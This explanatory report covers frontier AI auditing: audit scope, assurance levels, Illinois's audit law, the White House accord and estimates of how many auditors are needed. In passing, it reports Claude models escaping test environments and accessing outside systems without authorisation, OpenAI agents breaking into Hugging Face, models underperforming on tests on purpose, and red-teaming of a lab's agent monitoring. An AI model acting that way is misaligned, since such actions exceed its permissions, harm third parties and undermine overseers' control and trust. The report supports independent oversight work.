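# The supply of qualified auditors for frontier AI: how fast it can grow without losing quality

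## What auditors of frontier AI do and who now requires them

In a frontier AI audit, an outside expert checks whether a leading AI developer's safety and security claims are true and whether its practices are good enough. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems, roughly those within a year of the best. The auditor examines information the public never sees, such as unreleased models, security arrangements and internal records, and gives a conclusion that outsiders can use. Similarly, a financial auditor reads a company's private books and signs a public opinion on them.

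Until recently, AI developers in the United States could choose whether to bring in outside experts. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly audits of large developers. In September six AI companies promised President Donald Trump that outside auditors would check their safety controls, and in December they agreed to hire those auditors by the end of the month. Few people can do this work. Some who worry about the shortage think governments should require audits now and let demand draw in new auditors. Others want standards in place before the field grows, or would rather have government staff do the audits. Which approach is right depends largely on what the audits involve and how much auditing the new rules require.

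### What makes it an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the job. Some of its 48 authors work at groups that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so the paper is partly a description of a market by people who already work in it. Under its definition, an auditor uses deep access to a company's non-public information to verify specific claims, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and to evaluate the company's systems and practices against relevant standards.

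People in the field also commonly use "evaluation" more narrowly, to mean a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can write working malware. Such a test is one part of an audit.

To see how an audit differs from related kinds of work, suppose a developer claims that its test environments keep models off the open internet, and that its monitoring would catch any model that got out. Anthropic has already disclosed four cases in which its Claude models got onto the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

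An evaluation would measure how good the model is at breaking out of its test environment. In a red-team exercise, people deliberately attack the environment, which can reveal holes but can't rule out ones that nobody tried. An internal review could check the same things, perhaps better, because the reviewers know the systems, but they work for the company whose launch date depends on the result. Some companies hold management-system certificates, such as those against ISO/IEC 42001 (the international standard for managing AI within an organisation). These confirm that a company has policies, named people in charge and a procedure for fixing problems, but not that its test environment is secure.

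The auditor has to decide whether the claim is true, state how sure an outsider can be, and take responsibility for that conclusion. Evaluations, red-teaming and internal reviews can all provide evidence for the decision.

Some products already mix these categories. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, and the AI Underwriting Company have announced a package that combines a SOC 2 examination (an accountant's report on a service company's controls) and technical tests of AI agents, with new tests every quarter. The example comes from Avani Desai in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Desai runs Schellman, which itself sells AI assurance. Because the package covers agents, a reader could learn little from a good result about how the developer of the underlying model guards its test environments.

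Organisations can be accredited for this work, and individuals can be certified. An authority accredits a firm by formally recognising that it is competent to audit or to issue certificates. Individuals earn personal certification by passing an exam or meeting an experience requirement. Neither credential requires the other, so an accredited firm can send an auditor who holds no personal certificate.

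### One engagement from start to finish

Frontier AI auditing has no settled procedure yet. Developers who give outsiders non-public information mostly do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and Brundage and colleagues note that the developer can heavily influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. The claim about sealed test environments shows how an audit would run if a developer adopted their proposals.

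The auditor and the developer start by agreeing on scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits as a whole to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the system; theft of models or user data; and social harms, such as addiction to AI. They also want the auditor to look at the whole company, including its hardware and governance, because it is easy to check one component and draw a conclusion about everything. For example, a test environment may be perfectly sealed while another team runs the same model on an open network. Narrowing the scope is also the easiest way for a developer to get a favourable report. Desai describes an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope, runs the tests and issues a favourable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system.

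To check this claim, the auditor would next want access to the network configuration, logs from past test runs, incident records, the monitoring code and a copy of the model to experiment with. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives a general list that runs from model internals and training processes to governance records and the allocation of computing power, with access in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence sought. Developers have good reasons to guard much of this, so the paper proposes showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or having an AI system summarise what no outsider may read directly. Both arrangements affect staffing. An audit firm needs people whom a developer will trust on site, and they can't all work remotely.

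Testing is the part of an audit closest to research. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should choose their own measures and pass marks, since otherwise they only confirm that a company passes the tests it picked for itself. They also argue that auditors should protect those criteria against gaming. Another difficulty is that a capable model may perform badly on purpose. Even when models don't do this, building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure is "notoriously difficult", according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). So a firm can't simply hand testing to trainees with a manual. Still, Brundage and colleagues note that two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety issues, which the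 developers then addressed. Those tests didn't include the company-wide review that an audit adds.

The auditor also interviews staff to find out whether anyone follows the documented procedures. For example, the auditor can ask who gets the alert when a model reaches an outside address overnight, whether that person can stop the run, and whether anyone has ever done so. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. Interviews can help reveal this pressure, which people seldom write down in governance records.

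The auditor then has to judge whether the evidence supports the developer's claim. Suppose the logs contain two hundred test runs, a model escaped in two of them, and the alarm went off once. One auditor might call the claim false, while another might call it broadly true with an exception that needs fixing. The paper offers the company's own policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice as standards for deciding. The field is young and has few established best practices, so the decision depends heavily on the auditor's experience. The company gets a structured chance to correct factual errors, but it shouldn't get to negotiate the conclusion. Desai thinks independence matters most when a developer disputes a finding or presses the evaluator to narrow it.

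The audit report sets out the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The board and executives receive all of it, a regulator sometimes does, and everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version. Developers keep changing their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions fail. Deep reviews would take place periodically and after a major release or serious incident, with automated monitoring in between, so an "annual audit" would take much more work than one visit a year.

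An engagement like this needs several kinds of people. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and attacks, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance, internal controls and evidence. In her view, neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Schellman employs assurance professionals and gains if the rules give them a role, but the steps above support her view, since a good malware researcher may never have tested whether a board committee does its job. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without the full range of skills subcontract or form consortia.

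### The four assurance levels

The number and kind of people an audit needs depend on how much the auditor may take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, which they equate with the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole organisation. The auditor makes fewer assumptions still at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 can rule out material deception by the company.

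They would start all frontier AI at AAL-1 and want the handful of developers at the very front to reach AAL-2 soon. They say the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Cost and time tend to rise with each level because the auditor checks more things directly. A small team of model testers might manage an AAL-1 audit, but AAL-2 calls for people who can also inspect security and governance.

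### Illinois and the other states

California and New York passed frontier AI laws before Illinois did, and those laws generally have developers assess their own risks and disclose the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois act as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) requires each covered developer to retain an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) reports that the bill passed the legislature with broad support. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), though Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026)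 gives the date as July 7.

Few companies fall under the duty. It applies to "large frontier developers", which must have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explained before the signing. The act also focuses on extreme harm. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, begins its definition of catastrophic risk with a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. A developer must write and publish a framework for handling such risks, covering mitigations, cybersecurity and internal governance, and update it each year. If "compliance" includes keeping to that framework, as seems likely, the developer will have written much of the standard that its auditor uses.

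The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its audit requirement doesn't start until January 1, 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). MultiState writes in *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* that the delay gives the safety community roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will need. McDermott lists the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency as enforcers of the act, while MultiState lists only the attorney general. Private citizens can't sue under it.

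A newspaper column that CPA Practice Advisor republished as *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) complains that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". That is slightly overstated, since METR and others already do parts of the work. But the phrase "independent third party" covers only the auditor's independence, not whether the auditor has the skill to, for example, tell a sealed test environment from a leaky one.

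California and Virginia have instead started with the auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article from a group that advised legislators on some of these measures, lists two California measures. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (IVOs). Several US bills use this name for private bodies that a government approves to audit AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia's HB 797 has a legislative commission study how the state could license IVOs and recommend a bill, which legislators might take up in early 2027.

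As the Coalition describes them, none of these three measures requires a developer to commission an audit, but they could still affect the Illinois audits. Several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, and auditors may well have to join the California register before working on site there. Depending on how hard it is to join, the register could raise the quality of the few available auditors or reduce their number further.

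### Federal drafts and the European code

Congress has so far produced only draft proposals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2 with Representative Lori Trahan among its sponsors, has a section on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a subtitle headed "Transparency, Independent Verification, and Whistleblower Protections". As a discussion draft, it creates no work for auditors, but it shows that independent verification is on the federal agenda. A federal statute could cover many of the same companies that Illinois covers.

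The European Union relies on outside evaluations of models. The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025, and developers can voluntarily sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most powerful models, those that the Act treats as posing systemic risk. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to their own testing. To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk at issue and experience testing models. This is evaluation in the narrow sense and is tied to a particular model, whereas Illinois calls for a yearly review of the company.

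The code lets a signatory go without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the signatory searched early, for instance through a public call, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. A shortage of evaluators therefore need not delay a release under the code. The drafters evidently expected that there might be too few evaluators, and they chose to let the developer proceed with a larger margin for uncertainty, which the developer itself estimates.

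### The White House accord

The nearest deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document with no legal force. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI. Mascellino describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent board members receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, although the signatories conceded that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump,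 AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord's wording on auditors is loose. Companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and this partner assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Because the text says "or evaluator", a group that only tests models could fill the role. Controls can also operate as intended and still be too weak. An auditor who followed the accord to the letter would confirm that the alarm on the test environment rings when it should, without asking whether one alarm is enough. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors assess both whether controls work and whether they are adequate.

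As Desai points out, the accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of their work. A working auditor similarly argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that rules would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less. Both writers come from the industry that would gain from such rules, but the gap they describe is in the accord's text.

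On December 3 the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of Elon Musk's xAI, and the White House announced a timetable. According to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company has until the end of December to set up its internal team and to engage an outside auditor, whose job is to "monitor model safety". "Monitor" suggests continuing oversight, which would take more staff than the occasional assessment the September text seems to describe, though it may just be loose drafting. Minimum internal standards for the companies' controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then.

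A company can hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor would most naturally check against, which is awkward for the auditor. The company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that auditors have no date by which they must finish.

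## How many auditors there are and how many are needed

There is no official count of the people who could audit a frontier AI developer. The best evidence on how many people the work takes comes from a few engagements whose team size and length are public. On plausible assumptions, yearly audits and regular risk evaluations of eight large developers would need between 40 and 150 full-time people, or several hundred on the strictest view of what an audit team must contain. The current supply is small, and only part of it is free to work on any one job.

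### The specialist evaluators

Most outsiders who test frontier models in depth work at a few specialist organisations. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies what AI agents can do on their own and how far AI is speeding up AI research. Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive people. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, studies how models behave, and SecureBio works on biological risks. The consultancy Accenture has also entered the field through its AI unit, Faculty. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators Anthropic already works with, and says Anthropic is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

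No one knows how many of these organisations' staff could carry out a frontier audit. METR's November update on model capabilities, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), lists eleven authors. METR therefore has at least eleven technical staff, but it also employs others, many of whom do different work. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes staff building longer test tasks, repeating a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up work, contributing to two evaluation standards and helping companies write their safety policies. The gap between total staff and qualified staff is far wider at Accenture, which employs hundreds of thousands of people, hardly any of whom could tell whether a model was failing a test on purpose.

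The same few organisations also work with many of the developers and public bodies that need evaluators. METR lists past risk-assessment pilots with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also partners with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office. So if a regulator and a developer each count the evaluators available to them, they may be counting the same people.

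AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from September 2026 in which more than 100 people call on all frontier developers to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. The signatories include the heads of smaller testing groups such as FAR.AI, Vals AI and Meridian Labs, which suggests that the field is broader than Anthropic's list. But many of the others are professors or policy specialists, so the letter isn't a list of available auditors. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law professor who signed it and teaches some of the relevant skills, told Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, that "the AI universe is a very small one".

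### The wider AI assurance industry

A much larger industry sells checks on AI systems of all kinds. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports more than 524 such companies in the UK, which together added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, or roughly £1.9 million each. Assuming each worker adds £80,000 to £100,000 a year, an ordinary range for professional services, the industry employs between 10,000 and 13,000 people in the UK alone.

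That number should not be compared with the demand for frontier audits. The department defines assurance broadly, as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, and it includes work that companies do on their own systems. It says independent third-party firms make up a relatively small portion of the market. Even an independent firm may spend its time on something like a bank's lending model, which is very different from checking whether an unreleased frontier model can escape its test environment.

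People who check governance and controls at banks or cloud companies could learn to do compliance audits at an AI developer. Model evaluations are harder to staff this way, so the shortage is probably worst among technical evaluators. A law that mainly requires compliance audits would strain the supply of auditors less than one that also requires frequent model tests.

### What recent engagements have taken

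In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who get company equipment, workspace in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools similar to what the company's own risk assessment teams have. METR is allowed to publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them.

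By then METR had already spent two months on a separate engagement at Anthropic, the best-documented of its kind. Anthropic had said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how large the speed-up was. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

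Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Their main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. They thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR had also read the private version of the August report and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "not yet two", and catching that takes an outsider with access and a good grasp of statistics.

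The engagement also had serious limits. The team worked from records and interviews, and Brinsa writes that it neither asked to try the unreleased models nor was given the chance. Anthropic could decline requests. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the engagement, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

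METR spent about 28 person-weeks (two and a half people for eleven weeks) answering one main question. It also produced a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither document covers biological weapons or the theft of models, which an audit of the whole company would have to cover.

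Smaller jobs have needed far fewer people. METR reports that one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. By contrast, METR's small team investigating the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had about 1,300 agent transcripts to read, some millions of tokens long. The team relied heavily on AI to get through them, using about $400,000 worth, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026).

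The size of these engagements also depended on how much developers were willing to show. With broader access, METR might have sent more people or kept them there longer, so past team sizes probably understate the staff a full audit would need.

### A worked estimate of demand

The following calculation uses illustrative round numbers to show how the total changes. Suppose the rules cover eight developers. Each has one compliance audit and three evaluations of catastrophic risk a year, which is about the schedule in a bill before the Massachusetts legislature, as Irwin describes it. That makes 32 engagements a year. Suppose also that an auditor can spend 40 weeks a year on engagements, and the rest goes to leave, training and gaps between jobs.

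With six people working for eight weeks, each engagement takes 48 person-weeks, and all 32 take 1,536. Dividing by 40 gives about 38 full-time auditors. With 15 people working for 12 weeks, each engagement takes 180 person-weeks and all 32 take 5,760, which would require 144 auditors.

| Developers | Team size | Weeks per engagement | Person-weeks a year | Full-time auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
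| 8 | 6 | 8 | 1,536 | 38 |
| 8 | 6 | 12 | 2,304 | 58 |
| 8 | 15 | 8 | 3,840 | 96 |
| 8 | 15 | 12 | 5,760 | 144 |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 3,840 | 96 |
| 20 | 15 | 12 | 14,400 | 360 |

The factors are multiplied together, so doubling any of them doubles the number of auditors needed. Team size matters most within these ranges because it is the least certain. Going from six people to 15 raises the need by 150%, while going from eight weeks to twelve raises it by only 50%. Coverage can matter just as much as team size, since a law with a lower revenue threshold than Illinois's $500 million might reach 20 developers, which would also raise the total by 150%.

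METR's assessment gives a rough check on these numbers. If each of the 24 risk evaluations took 28 person-weeks, and each of the eight compliance audits took the full 180, the work would require about 53 auditors. But METR looked at only one area of risk. If each evaluation covered four areas, at 28 person-weeks per area, the total would rise to about 103. The high figure of 144 is therefore reasonable, and the low figure of 38 looks too low for anything deeper than a narrow check.

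The figure of 40 weeks may also be too high. If evaluators spend half the year on research, they have about 20 weeks left for audits, which would double every figure in the last column. Stopping this research would free up time at first, but it is how evaluators keep up with the models, so their audits would probably get worse later.

The number of auditors needed at one time can also be much higher than the annual average. Eight compliance audits with teams of 15 come to 36 full-time jobs spread over a year, but if all eight fell in the same twelve weeks, they would need 120 people at once. Audits could easily cluster this way because the Illinois requirement begins on the same day for every developer and the companies that signed the White House accord share a single deadline for hiring. A regulator could lower the peak by staggering the due dates, without training more auditors.

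Embedded teams have to be counted differently because they stay at a developer all year. Six people at each of eight developers would fill 48 posts, and covering those posts for 52 weeks takes about 62 auditors if each can work 40 weeks. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from multiple organisations, and the AI Evaluator Forum letter asks every frontier developer to do the same across a range of risk areas. Three teams of six at each of the eight developers would take about 187 auditors. Nat Purser, who directs US policy at AVERI, a nonprofit that designs audit standards, told Irwin that ongoing auditing is "a really intensive ask", though she does not think the problem is insurmountable.

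### If the audit team must match the developer's

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would set a much higher bar. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that he thinks an audit team needs expertise that matches the development team's, role for role. If no one on the audit team knows how to do a particular job, the team can't check whether the developer did it well.

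Suppose, again only for illustration, that a developer has 40 distinct roles that affect a model's safety, from choosing training data to guarding the model's weights. Assigning one auditor to each role for twelve weeks in all 32 engagements would take 384 full-time auditors, or 960 with 20 developers. Both figures are far above any plausible estimate of the current supply.

Chiodo's rule would require much less labour if specialists, in data filtering for example, didn't have to stay for the whole audit. If each of the 40 came for four weeks, the total would fall to 128, which is less than for the team of 15 working twelve weeks. The difficulty would then be finding 40 different kinds of expert and scheduling them. For some roles, the only people who understand the work well may be employed by the developers.

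METR's record is partial evidence against Chiodo's rule. A handful of its people, without counterparts for most of Anthropic's roles, still found that the company's public statement had been on the cautious side, and one person found holes in the company's monitoring. Auditors can often spot bad work without being able to do the job themselves. But these were narrow questions that suited METR's staff, and the findings don't cover the rest of the company. Something closer to Chiodo's rule seems right when the conclusion is about the whole developer, at least for the roles where a mistake would be most dangerous.

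Chiodo also told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. Interviews are slow, and two auditors can't divide up a conversation with an engineer as they can a pile of logs. This limits how much adding staff will shorten an audit.

### Why a headcount overstates the supply

Even an accurate count of qualified auditors would be higher than the number who could take a given job, partly because skills don't transfer easily between risks. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing survey response as a "no", and that the survey was too small and too coarse to show much. Someone with research training is likely to catch such problems, but might not know whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work in a laboratory. A virologist, in turn, might not notice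 the problems with the survey.

Conflicts of interest rule out more people. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The AI Evaluator Forum letter proposes a stricter rule, which would bar organisations that have other significant commercial business with a frontier developer. That could exclude consultancies, which often make their money by installing the same developers' models for clients. METR's staff have helped companies develop their safety policies, and under the Illinois law an auditor may have to judge a developer against such a policy. A strict rule against checking your own work could therefore keep METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, out of some audits.

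The rules on auditors' independence may well get stricter. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) attacks AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independent evaluations, because its check on employment doesn't cover recent jobs at a developer, past consulting or pending job offers. He thinks the standard makes evaluators captured by the industry look independent. The paper is polemical, but the gap matters in practice. During METR's assessment of Anthropic, one team member had been discussing a role there and received an offer. Bot Mutiny reports that this person turned it down, that METR disclosed it and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work. The assessment had staff time equal to only two and a half people, so losing even one person would have hurt. Closing these gaps would make audits more credible, but it would also exclude many of the people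 who know frontier development best, because they learned it by working at a developer.

Confidentiality makes it hard to move the remaining auditors around. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. A company with that worry would probably object if an auditor who had seen the unredacted version started work at a competitor a month later. But leaving auditors where they are also causes problems. Chiodo warned Krywko that people with a desk and a badge who go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their new friends. An audit firm that rotates its staff to avoid this needs more of them, and each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

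Some work also requires a security clearance. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, an evaluator may need to compare its answers with classified information, which even a skilled tester can't do without clearance.

These limits compound. In a hypothetical pool of 100 capable auditors, 20 might know enough biology for a job that also requires a clearance. If a quarter of those 20 have ties to the developer, and a third of the rest are cleared, five people are left, and some of them will already be working on another audit.

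## The case for requiring audits now

One response to the shortage is to require audits anyway, on the theory that a legal requirement will lead more people to become auditors. Few people will train for work that developers can cancel whenever they like, so a government that waits for enough auditors may wait indefinitely. Illinois has more or less taken this approach by giving the field until January 2028 to produce qualified auditors. The Massachusetts bill would create more work for auditors. Nat Purser of AVERI thinks the field can overcome the shortage.

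### Why a legal duty might create auditors

Suppose a firm would have to spend $6 million to recruit and train an audit team, which would then earn $3 million a year for as long as developers kept buying audits. If audits are voluntary, the firm might put the chance that its clients stop for good at 50% each year, including the first. It could then expect to earn about $2.9 million over five years, so it shouldn't build the team. If the law requires audits and the chance of repeal is 10% each year, expected earnings over the same period rise to about $11 million. These numbers are invented, but they show how a legal requirement could make the team a good investment even if the price of an audit stayed the same.

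Individuals face a similar choice. Someone who can find holes in a frontier model's safeguards could probably get a job building safeguards at a developer, and might reasonably prefer that to a career that depends on developers' goodwill. A mandate wouldn't remove all the risk of an auditing career, because a developer that disliked one auditor's findings could hire another. But the total amount of audit work would no longer depend on whether developers chose to be audited.

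The second premise is that auditors learn by auditing. Brundage and colleagues point out that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, which rarely reveal whether a company softened or withheld bad results. A trainee can practise attacking a released model at home, but needs inside access to practise reading a developer's incident logs or asking its engineers who can stop a training run. As long as access is voluntary, only the few organisations that developers choose to let in will gain that experience.

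Waiting is also risky, because developers continue to assess themselves while their systems advance. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. An audit might not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, but the break-in happened about eighteen months before the Illinois audit requirement begins.

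This last premise is the weakest of the three, because it assumes that an early, shallow audit is better than none. That is true if readers understand how little the auditor checked. If they mistake a shallow audit for a deep one, they may trust a developer more than they would have with no audit.

### What Anthropic and Accenture have promised

The biggest sign so far that demand attracts supply came on September 18, 2026, when Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture's Faculty unit will lead the work, which includes red-teaming Anthropic's models, testing their safeguards and assessing their alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends).

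The $2 billion that the companies expect to spend over five years is $400 million a year. If half of it went on computing and software, and each evaluator cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the rest would support 400 people. That is well above the earlier estimate of 40 to 150 for eight developers. So if the companies do spend that much, the main constraint would be finding 400 people who can do the work, rather than money.

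It is less clear how much of this capacity could be used for independent auditing. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although the company says that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Under an earlier commercial partnership, Anthropic said it would make the tool available to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's proposed ban on evaluators with significant commercial ties to a developer would probably rule Accenture out. Rival developers might also hesitate to open their systems to a firm so close to Anthropic.

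Little has come of the promise yet, which is unsurprising after less than three months. METR's embedded team still has the clearest public record, and METR was already doing this work. Other established firms, such as Schellman, have entered only related markets, though work there could give assurance staff some relevant experience.

The deal is also only partial evidence for a mandate. Anthropic describes it as a step towards a commitment that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in an essay. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) connects it to growing pressure from regulators, companies and researchers. Illinois had enacted its law ten weeks earlier, so the prospect of compulsory audits may have played some part. The deal does suggest that a rich, willing buyer can get a large firm to invest, but a mandate would matter most for developers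 that aren't willing.

### What happened when New York City required AI audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is a better test because it requires audits. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions have had to have an independent auditor check those tools for race and sex bias each year. They must also publish a summary of the results.

The required arithmetic is simple. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the "impact ratio" for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no pass mark.

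In late 2023, for *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found only 18 audit reports, and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants about the tools. Employers without a report weren't necessarily breaking the law, which applies only when a tool replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a report may have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell which it is. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

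By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Eleven auditors produced the reports, and three of them (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced 56%. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by a new one in 2024, even though the law requires a new audit every year. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, so the actual number of audits was somewhat higher.

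A lack of auditors doesn't seem to have held the law back. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, and blame the law's vague definitions, industry lobbying over its scope and the difficulty of getting data. The auditors had backgrounds in software engineering, social statistics, human resources and occupational psychology, and many of them audited existing clients. Some suppliers also looked for ways to do the work faster. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing firm built to do this. So the duty attracted enough suppliers for a small market, and many of them seem to have been existing firms adding a service.

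Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said that broader advice on responsible AI paid better than audits, which clients might buy only once a year. If the same is true for frontier AI, a mandate could produce more consultants who prepare developers for audits than auditors who carry them out, and both groups would be recruiting the same people.

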